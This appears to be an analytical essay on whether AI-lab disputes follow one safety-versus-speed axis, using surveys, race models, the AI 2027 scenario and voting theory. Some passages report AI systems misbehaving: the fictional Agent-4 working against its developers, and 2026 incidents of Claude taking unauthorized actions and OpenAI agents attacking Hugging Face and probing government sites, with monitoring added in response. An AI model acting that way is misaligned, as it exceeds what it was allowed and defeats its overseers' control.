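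Caution and distrust of OpenAI's leaders overlap enough that merging them into one dimension would misplace only a few known people, such as Murati and Musk. Research taste needs a separate dimension, making at least two, because LeCun, Tworek and their opponents all wanted to move fast. Commercial strategy may be a third, but the prior-views column has a dash for all five commercial disputes. Nobody has published what Hitzig, Kalinowski or the Maven petitioners thought about pace beforehand. Their demands were not about speed, but they may still have been the sort of people who sign petitions to slow AI down.

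### Interviews with insiders

Evidence about groups could help, because it doesn't depend on a dispute becoming public. One example is New York Magazine's October 2026 interviews with eight former lab employees. 不懂经 describes five of them in some detail, and no two of the five have quite the same complaint.

Coxon decided to leave after talking with Anthropic's head of research about the company's plans for the coming year. By his account, some people in these conversations no longer expected regulation or international agreement to arrive in time. This disagreement is as much about politics as about caution, since someone who has given up on governments has more reason to race. Jeff Wu, who worked on OpenAI's superalignment team and then at Anthropic, compared how the two companies justified building more powerful AI. He said OpenAI stressed the benefits of AI and played down the worst risks,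 while Anthropic stressed the risks and needed its competitors to be villains.

Pamela Mishkin, who had led economic research at OpenAI, was more worried about workers. She thought debates about safety jumped from present-day bias to human extinction and neglected the economic shock in between. Miles Brundage, a former head of policy research at OpenAI, founded AVERI to audit AI companies because he didn't think they should audit themselves. Kokotajlo complained that OpenAI's leaders listened carefully, agreed, and then did nothing.

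On a generous reading, Coxon, Wu and Kokotajlo belong on the safety-speed axis, while Mishkin and Brundage fit other divisions better. But eight people are a small sample, and all of them left and were willing to talk to a magazine about it. The sample excludes people who might have disagreed with them, including those who stayed, the managers the eight criticized, and those who left only for better jobs.

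The journalist Jasmine Sun told 80,000 Hours that she interviewed researchers who had stayed at frontier labs, some of them friends and some strangers, for an hour each about their broad views on AI. These interviews come closer to the evidence needed to answer the question, although she chose people informally and did not set out to count anything.

*Big Picture AI Safety* (2024) reports interviews with 17 AI safety experts, which show differences within the cautious camp, much as Aldrich and his colleagues recommended looking within parties in Congress. When asked about their movement's mistakes, some named its support for the leading AI companies, which they thought had fed the race, and some named its advocacy of an unhelpful pause. People who share a fear of AI can evidently disagree about both labs and pauses. The interviewer chose participants for diversity of opinion, which makes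 disagreement look more common than it is. The sample also included nobody from MIRI, Nate Soares's institute, so it probably missed some of the most worried people.

### A survey that found two worldviews

Severin Field's survey, *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), is the nearest thing to a scaling study of AI experts. Field emailed 1,090 people and received 111 responses. He asked how far they agreed with nine statements about AI risk, how well they knew certain technical terms, and how soon they wanted human-level AI. He concluded that the answers formed two worldviews. In one, AI is a controllable tool, its catastrophic risks are overstated, and people can always switch it off. In the other, AI is an uncontrollable agent that will develop drives of its own.

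The survey gives the one-axis reading some support, because beliefs about danger went together with preferences about pace, at least among people who answer surveys about AI risk. People with the tool view also tended to want human-level AI sooner. Average agreement with the statement about switching AI off was 3.4 out of 5 among those who wanted human-level AI soon and 1.8 among those who never wanted it built.

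However, correlated answers don't establish two camps. Height and weight are correlated, but most people are somewhere in the middle rather than either tall and heavy or short and light. Field also drew a link between two beliefs whenever their correlation reached 0.25. At that level, one answer accounts for only about 6% of the variation in the other (0.25 squared). *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025), which models the economic value of avoiding an AI catastrophe, states his finding more strongly, citing him as having identified "two polarized camps".

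One of the nine statements is nearly a direct test of safety against speed: "Safety work often slows important progress and wastes time." Only 17% agreed. Industry respondents rejected it most firmly, averaging 1.86, compared with 2.14 for safety researchers and 2.29 for academics. On whether catastrophic risks are overstated, safety researchers averaged 1.57 and industry respondents 3.57. These figures suggest that experts disagree a lot about the danger but very little about whether safety work gets in the way.

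That is weak evidence against the one-axis reading because of the sample. Two thirds of the respondents were academics, and only 16% worked in industry. The industry averages appear to come from 14 people and the safety researchers' averages from seven. Field doesn't say how many of them, if any, worked at a frontier lab. People at universities can dismiss a conflict between safety and launch dates more easily than people who have to meet those dates.

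Nearly all of Field's questions were about AI and its risks, so AI risk was bound to be the main division in the answers. Field did not ask respondents whether they trusted their chief executive, whom their company should sell to, or whether a colleague had ever taken computers they needed, so even a large sample of lab employees could not have revealed the other divisions.

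## What a one-axis model does to forecasts

People who forecast what AI companies will do often focus on a single divide, as Field's survey did. They ask how much safety a company, a committee or a country will give up for speed, and infer the rest from the answer. This is a reasonable starting point, but a forecast has to identify which side will win a dispute as well as what the two sides are. When people disagree about two things at once, the same group can produce several different winners.

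### A race with one choice per team

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents the best-known model of this kind, in which *n* teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability *c*, a random number between 0 and µ, and chooses a level of safety *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Its score is *c* − *s*, so every precaution slows the team down, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI succeeds with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

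A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* stands for enmity. The team doesn't care who wins if *e* is 0, and considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster if *e* is 1.

In the simplest case, no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. Suppose all the teams have chosen the same *s*, and one of them considers cutting its safety by a tiny amount ε. Its chance of winning rises by about ε/µ, and each win it takes from a rival is worth *s* × *e*. Against this, it had a 1/*n* chance of winning anyway, and in that case it now runs an extra risk ε of disaster. The gain and the loss balance when

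*s* = µ ÷ (*e* × *n*)

or at complete safety, if the formula gives more than 1. With µ and *e* both equal to 1, two teams choose *s* = ½, and the chance of disaster is 50%. With five teams it is 80%. If the two teams halve their enmity, they have no reason to cut safety at all.

More surprisingly, the risk in the two-team example rises from 50% to 67% if both teams know each other's capabilities. The leader can then see how close its rival is, and when the gap is small, it cuts precautions until the rival would gain nothing by cutting further. A team that knew nothing about capabilities would have to choose the same level of precaution whatever the gap.

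This model puts teams' choices on one axis, but every team fears disaster equally, so differences in caution don't explain what they choose. Teams cut corners because they have rivals and mind losing to them, and *e* is closer to a measure of how much people care about control. Musk's fear of Google in 2017 was of this sort.

The model also treats each team as a single decision-maker and keeps the number of teams fixed. Disputes inside labs can change that number. If one of the two teams splits over who is in charge, the race has three teams and the chance of disaster rises from 50% to 67%, even though nobody has become less cautious. The paper also advises encouraging teams to merge, but a merged team chooses one level of safety only if its members can agree on who chooses it. Armstrong and colleagues list several refinements they left out, such as different levels of enmity between different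 teams, and thought the simple version was enough to be useful. It is enough to show why careful people might race, but it was never meant to predict how a board will vote.

### One vote, two endings

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland, Larsen and colleagues, 2025) is a much more detailed forecast. It follows OpenBrain, an invented company that leads the American AI race. In September 2027, its researchers find signs that their newest model, Agent-4, is working against them. The safety team wants to shelve it. The company's leaders are interested, but the evidence is circumstantial and a Chinese rival is two months behind. After a whistleblower leaks the safety team's memo, the government and the company set up a joint Oversight Committee, whose vote decides the fate of the world in the scenario.

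The story then splits into two endings. In one, the committee votes 6–4 to keep using Agent-4, and in 2030 its successors kill almost everyone. In the other, it votes 6–4 to slow down, and people stay in charge, although a small group of executives and officials ends up with enormous power. Two of the ten members would have to change their votes to get from one ending to the other.

The rest of the scenario involves more than safety versus speed. The White House considers replacing OpenBrain's chief executive but backs off when employees protest, much as OpenAI's directors had to in 2023. According to the official summary of *AI 2027*, the people making the decision stand to lose a lot of power if they slow down. Much of the slowdown ending is about who will command the AI, and some of the people involved fantasize about taking over the world. So control and loyalty are part of the story,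 but at the decisive moment they can only influence whether people vote to slow down or race.

The chief executive pretends to be neutral and proposes a compromise under which Agent-4 gets more safety training and closer monitoring while the company carries on at almost full speed. In the race ending of *AI 2027*, OpenBrain does more or less that. A committee member who wanted a real slowdown might have done better with different options, even with the same ten people voting.

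*AI 2027* defends its simplifications on the grounds that "the spirit of this project calls for concreteness", and that an abstract account of how things might go would have lost much of its value. It also describes the slowdown ending as a guess about what would keep humans in control, not a recommendation. Its authors ran about 25 tabletop exercises, explored other branches, and offered prizes for rival scenarios. I find most of this persuasive in outline, because readers can check a story with dates and vote counts against events, which they can't do with one that has six factions and no particular outcome.

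Since then, the revisions have mostly changed the dates. At publication, the authors considered 2027 the most likely year for artificial general intelligence, though their median estimates were somewhat later. At the end of 2025 they moved their estimates later still. The Irish Examiner's *AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity* reported that they now expected AI to code autonomously in the early 2030s and superintelligence to arrive in 2034. But in April 2026, according to AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo moved his median for an "automated coder" earlier, from late 2029 to mid 2028. That milestone is reached when an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for their work. By August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, estimated that events were moving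 70% to 90% as fast as in the scenario. They judged its prediction that China would nationalize AI research in mid-2026 to be less accurate.

Two other changes matter more for the one-axis reading. A follow-up scenario, *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control* (2026), gave OpenBrain two American competitors only a month behind it, because no single company seemed to be dominating the real race. In August, the forecasters also clarified that their dates assume development goes as fast as is technically feasible, which only some of them had been assuming until then.

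Leaving politics out simplifies a forecast, but anyone who wants an actual date has to include it, and it could change the date a lot. In July 2026, Kokotajlo, Larsen and others proposed a "verified slowdown" between the United States and China, which would spread the last stage of development over perhaps a decade instead of a single year, according to Axios' *First look* (2026). Whether anything like that happens depends on what many people decide and on how many things they disagree about.

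### Why the number of dimensions matters

A majority vote is fairly easy to predict if people disagree about only one thing. Suppose each voter has a favourite point on a line and likes options less the further they are from it in either direction. Economists call such preferences single-peaked. Duncan Black showed in 1948 that the favourite point of the middle, or median, voter then beats every alternative. Any lower option loses because the median voter and everyone above prefer the median point, and any higher option loses because the median voter and everyone below prefer it. A forecaster therefore needs to know only where the median voter stands, not who proposes the options or in what order they come up.

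With two dimensions, there is usually no stable winner. Charles Plott showed in 1967 that one generally exists only if the voters' favourite points balance around it in opposite pairs, which hardly ever happens by chance. Richard McKelvey showed in 1976 that without one, someone who controls the agenda can use a series of majority votes to move the group from any policy to any other.

In an invented example, a lab has three equal blocs, each with a favourite point on two scales from 0 to 10. The first scale is how much restraint on pace the bloc wants, and the second is how much authority it thinks the board should have over the chief executive. The product staff are at (2,2), the governance staff at (5,9) and the safety staff at (8,3). The safety staff want a lot of restraint but trust the chief executive more than they trust the directors. Given two options, each bloc votes for the one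 nearer its favourite point.

On pace alone, the blocs are at 2, 5 and 8, so the median is 5 and a one-axis forecaster would predict a restraint of 5. Now suppose the lab considers three packages, (5,3), (7,5) and (4,6). The distance from the product staff to (5,3) is √(3² + 1²), or about 3.16, and the other distances follow in the same way:

| Bloc | Distance to (5,3) | Distance to (7,5) | Distance to (4,6) |
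|---|---|---|---|
| Product staff (2,2) | 3.16 | 5.83 | 4.47 |
| Governance staff (5,9) | 6.00 | 4.47 | 3.16 |
| Safety staff (8,3) | 3.00 | 2.24 | 5.00 |

The package (7,5) beats (5,3) because it is closer to what the governance and safety staff want. But (4,6) beats (7,5) with the votes of the product and governance staff, and (5,3) beats (4,6) with the votes of the product and safety staff, so every package loses to one of the others.

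If there is time for only two votes, the package the chair holds back from the first vote wins. If the chair starts with (5,3) against (7,5) and then brings in (4,6), the result is a restraint of 4. Starting with (7,5) against (4,6) leads to 5, and starting with (5,3) against (4,6) leads to 7. Everyone in the lab holds the same views in all three cases. The forecaster could know every bloc's view on pace exactly and still be wrong, because the chair decides the result by choosing the order of votes.

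The outcome also depends on the voting rules. If the lab votes on pace and board authority separately, it ends up at (5,3), the median on each scale. Kenneth Shepsle argued in 1979 that legislatures often get stable results this way, by dividing questions among committees. So an AI company that decides on launches separately from governance disputes should be easier to predict than one that settles everything together.

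Plott's and McKelvey's results describe what can happen, but real directors rarely vote in circles. They get tired, dislike reversing themselves, and sometimes vote against their favourite option to block a worse one. Even a single vote, though, depends on who chose the two options. In November 2023 OpenAI's directors were choosing between keeping Altman and removing him. By the Monday after they removed him, Microsoft's job offers had added a third option. Within two days the outcome had reversed, and there is no sign that anyone had changed their mind about the pace of AI development.

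### Expectations checked against events

A second dimension is easy to find after the event. In 1975 the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff gave people an account of a nineteenth-century war between the British and the Gurkhas and told some of them how it had ended. Those who had been told an outcome thought it had been more likely than the others did, even when he asked them to answer as if they didn't know it. So a rival to the one-axis model should get credit only for a prediction that someone could have made beforehand from public information, and none if it would have explained the opposite result equally well.

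On 22 November 2023, the day after OpenAI's board agreed to take Altman back, Kevin Roose wrote in The New York Times that the battle between two views of AI appeared to be over: "Team Capitalism won. Team Leviathan lost." Team Leviathan was the side that wanted to restrain AI with extreme caution. For about a year his prediction looked right. OpenAI dissolved the superalignment team in May 2024, and that December it proposed to end the nonprofit's control of the business. The prediction did worse after that, as the nonprofit kept control, and by the summer of 2026 OpenAI was endorsing a petition about slowing down and was interrupting its own training runs.

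Someone who thought the 2023 fight was about control would have asked who could still stop Altman. The attorneys general of California and Delaware were an obvious answer, since OpenAI had been a charity from the start. But the same person might equally have predicted that a chief executive who had just beaten his board would get the structure he wanted, so the control reading deserves only partial credit. Toner and McCauley did better. In a May 2024 article for The Economist, they called on governments to step in, and a year later OpenAI dropped its plan after talks with two state governments. Toner and McCauley were right about where effective pressure would come from, though they had lost their own board seats and had reason to distrust the new board.

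Anthropic's change to its safety rules is a harder test for the axis. The company had promised to stop developing its models if it could not control their risks. According to The Straits Times' *‘They’re playing with our lives’: AI researcher quits Anthropic* (2026), it removed the promise in February 2026, arguing that if it paused alone, less cautious rivals would dominate the industry and make it less safe. Anyone who ranked the labs from cautious to fast would have expected Anthropic to be the last to drop such a promise.

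The race model predicts the change better than the ranking does. When teams know how close their rivals are, the leader takes fewer precautions as its lead shrinks, whatever its temperament. So a single scale can predict the change if it describes the pressure on a company rather than the company's character.

Anthropic refused the Pentagon's terms the same month, so it stayed rigid about customers while becoming more flexible about pace. A forecaster with a separate score for commercial strategy could have expected both, because Anthropic had long argued in public that it needed to stay at the frontier, and a promise to stop unilaterally conflicts with that argument. But Anthropic already held this view when it made the promise in 2023, so the view doesn't explain why the company waited until 2026 to become more flexible. A defender of the axis can also say that Anthropic had moved some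 way towards speed, in which case it should have been less willing to pause later in the year.

Anthropic had argued that it would not need to pause so long as it followed its safety rules, but it paused some training within months. OpenAI paused first, stopping some of its reinforcement learning for two weeks after its models attacked Hugging Face. *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (Mills and Sabin, 2026) reports that Anthropic disclosed at the start of September that it had also stopped the riskier kinds of reinforcement learning on unreleased models for several weeks, after Claude took unauthorized actions during security tests. Product teams stopped developing new features, and about 150 of their engineers moved to security, reliability and privacy work until they met set criteria for returning.

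Neither company stopped altogether. Nolan reports that on 28 August OpenAI began training a model it described as significantly more powerful than Astra, its most capable public model. Four weeks later it paused the training of its latest models again, because its agents had behaved in unexpected ways on federal government websites. Condon (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*, quotes the company as saying it would resume "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards" and that it expected to pause again in future. *AI 2027* depicted a single choice between slowing and racing in October 2027, but OpenAI was doing some of each more than a year before that date.

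The axis can explain the pauses if an alarming accident made everyone more cautious. But if OpenAI's leaders had become more cautious in August, it is odd that they started a bigger training run for a new model at the end of the month. A commercial explanation seems to fit both decisions. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic follows OpenAI in pausing some AI training following rogue agent hacks*, points out that the two companies were preparing to sell shares to the public. They had to look attentive to safety without losing customers to a rival with a better model. But hindsight makes this kind of explanation attractive, because the coming share sales would also have explained a decision to fix the systems quietly and never pause.

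A simpler account does better than either. Both companies had broken equipment and stopped to repair it. Anthropic told Axios that it wanted time to install real-time monitoring and strengthen its test environments. After its first pause, OpenAI added monitoring designed to alert staff within 30 minutes and to stop the model automatically if they couldn't resolve the alert in that time. The repairs explain why most training resumed once the new safeguards were running, and why a stronger model could go ahead. Someone could have predicted this in July from the accidents, without knowing anyone's views on pace, customers or control. The researcher known as roon wondered whether the petition led to the pauses, but it came out between the accidents and the pauses, so the timing can't separate its effect from that of the accidents.

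OpenAI's lobbying initially looks like the best evidence for the axis. Curi reports that Greg Brockman dropped a plan to give another $25 million to a pro-AI political group, which some researchers had openly criticized. Employees also say they helped move the company from resisting regulation to working with state lawmakers. OpenAI backed a transparency bill in Illinois and, at the last moment, a California bill requiring independent audits. The axis correctly predicts which way these researchers would push.

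The one-axis model doesn't predict that they would win. In 2024, cautious researchers at the same company had lost a long argument over computing power. The difference seems to be bargaining power. By 2026 the most sought-after researchers had pay packages worth hundreds of millions of dollars and could easily leave, and an OpenAI investor told Curi that chief executives had to prioritize safety and accept regulation to keep them. A forecaster could have known this in advance, since the staff had reversed one decision in 2023. But about a thousand Google employees failed to stop a military contract that same spring. Knowing that employees have power therefore helps a forecaster only with some idea of which employees have it and over which decisions.

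The change frustrated officials in Washington. Curi's sources say policymakers see AI companies as inconsistent because they oppose proposals at one time and support them at another. One source close to the administration complained that researchers had "neutered" OpenAI. If a company has a single position between caution and speed, a reversal means it has changed its mind or was never sincere. But in the invented lab, the majority's chosen level of restraint can go from 7 to 4 without any bloc changing its position. An official who negotiates with whoever currently speaks for the majority will find such a company unreliable.

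There are simpler explanations of OpenAI's reversals, though. Executives facing a public backlash may have decided that some regulation was coming and that it was better to help write it. OpenAI itself attributes its positions to how quickly its technology is advancing. A White House official called the company an incredible partner, so not everyone in Washington was frustrated. The unnamed critics may have disliked OpenAI's eventual positions more than how often it changed them.

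### The case for the simple model

Control best explains OpenAI's conversion, a separate score for customers best explains what happened at Anthropic in February, and accidents best explain the pauses. But a forecaster who can pick a different explanation after each event will always have one that fits. This is a serious objection to replacing one axis with six, and it can be quantified.

Five people can split into two camps in 15 ways, but a one-axis model allows only four of them. On a two-dimensional map where a straight line separates the camps, ten are possible, provided no three people are on the same line. In three dimensions the number is normally 14, and in four it is all 15. A four-dimensional model of five directors therefore fits any possible vote and predicts nothing. Statisticians call this overfitting, when a model with too many adjustable parts matches chance patterns in past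 cases and then fails on new ones. Researchers needed the long voting record of Congress to tell a real second dimension from noise, and AI companies have no comparable record.

Simple models have worked well in other fields. In 1979 the psychologist Robyn Dawes showed that adding up a few relevant measures, without carefully weighting them, often predicted outcomes such as students' later performance better than expert judgement did. Lifland and colleagues, the forecasters behind *AI 2027*, likewise describe a three-parameter version of their elaborate model of when AI will automate coding. Kokotajlo's median estimates are that AI currently doubles the speed of coding, that the gain beyond ordinary speed doubles every five months, and that full automation corresponds to a twentyfold speed-up. The gain then has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes about 4.2 doublings, or 21 months. That points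 to the spring of 2028, which is similar to the full model's results.

Lifland still sets his own forecasts later than his models' dates, to allow for mistakes and for things the models leave out. He did this with the original model behind *AI 2027*, and later thought his guess of 2030 for a superhuman coder looked better than the model's December 2028. This is a sensible way to use a simple model, but it depends on knowing whether the omissions make its dates too early or too late. Unforeseen problems usually delay a technology, but an omitted dispute over board authority could speed a company up or slow it down.

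The one-axis reading works best when divisions reinforce one another. In the invented lab, suppose the governance staff's favourite point moves from (5,9) to (5,2.5), on the straight line between those of the other two blocs. The cycle disappears and their favourite now beats every alternative. The chair's choice of agenda no longer matters, and a forecaster who knows only about pace correctly predicts a restraint of 5. OpenAI's board in 2023 was close to this case, so one score per person was nearly enough to predict who would vote against Altman.

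It is hard to tell whether the blocs still fit a single axis, and people like Murati, who didn't fit the pattern, are the first sign that they don't. A forecaster could start with pace and add a second score only after naming, in advance, a decision where it would change the prediction. Suppose an AI company postpones a launch for three more months of testing but hides from its directors why the tests failed. If the board is divided over pace, the cautious directors should be satisfied. If it is divided over candour, they should be angrier than before, and some of the directors who wanted to launch on time should join them.
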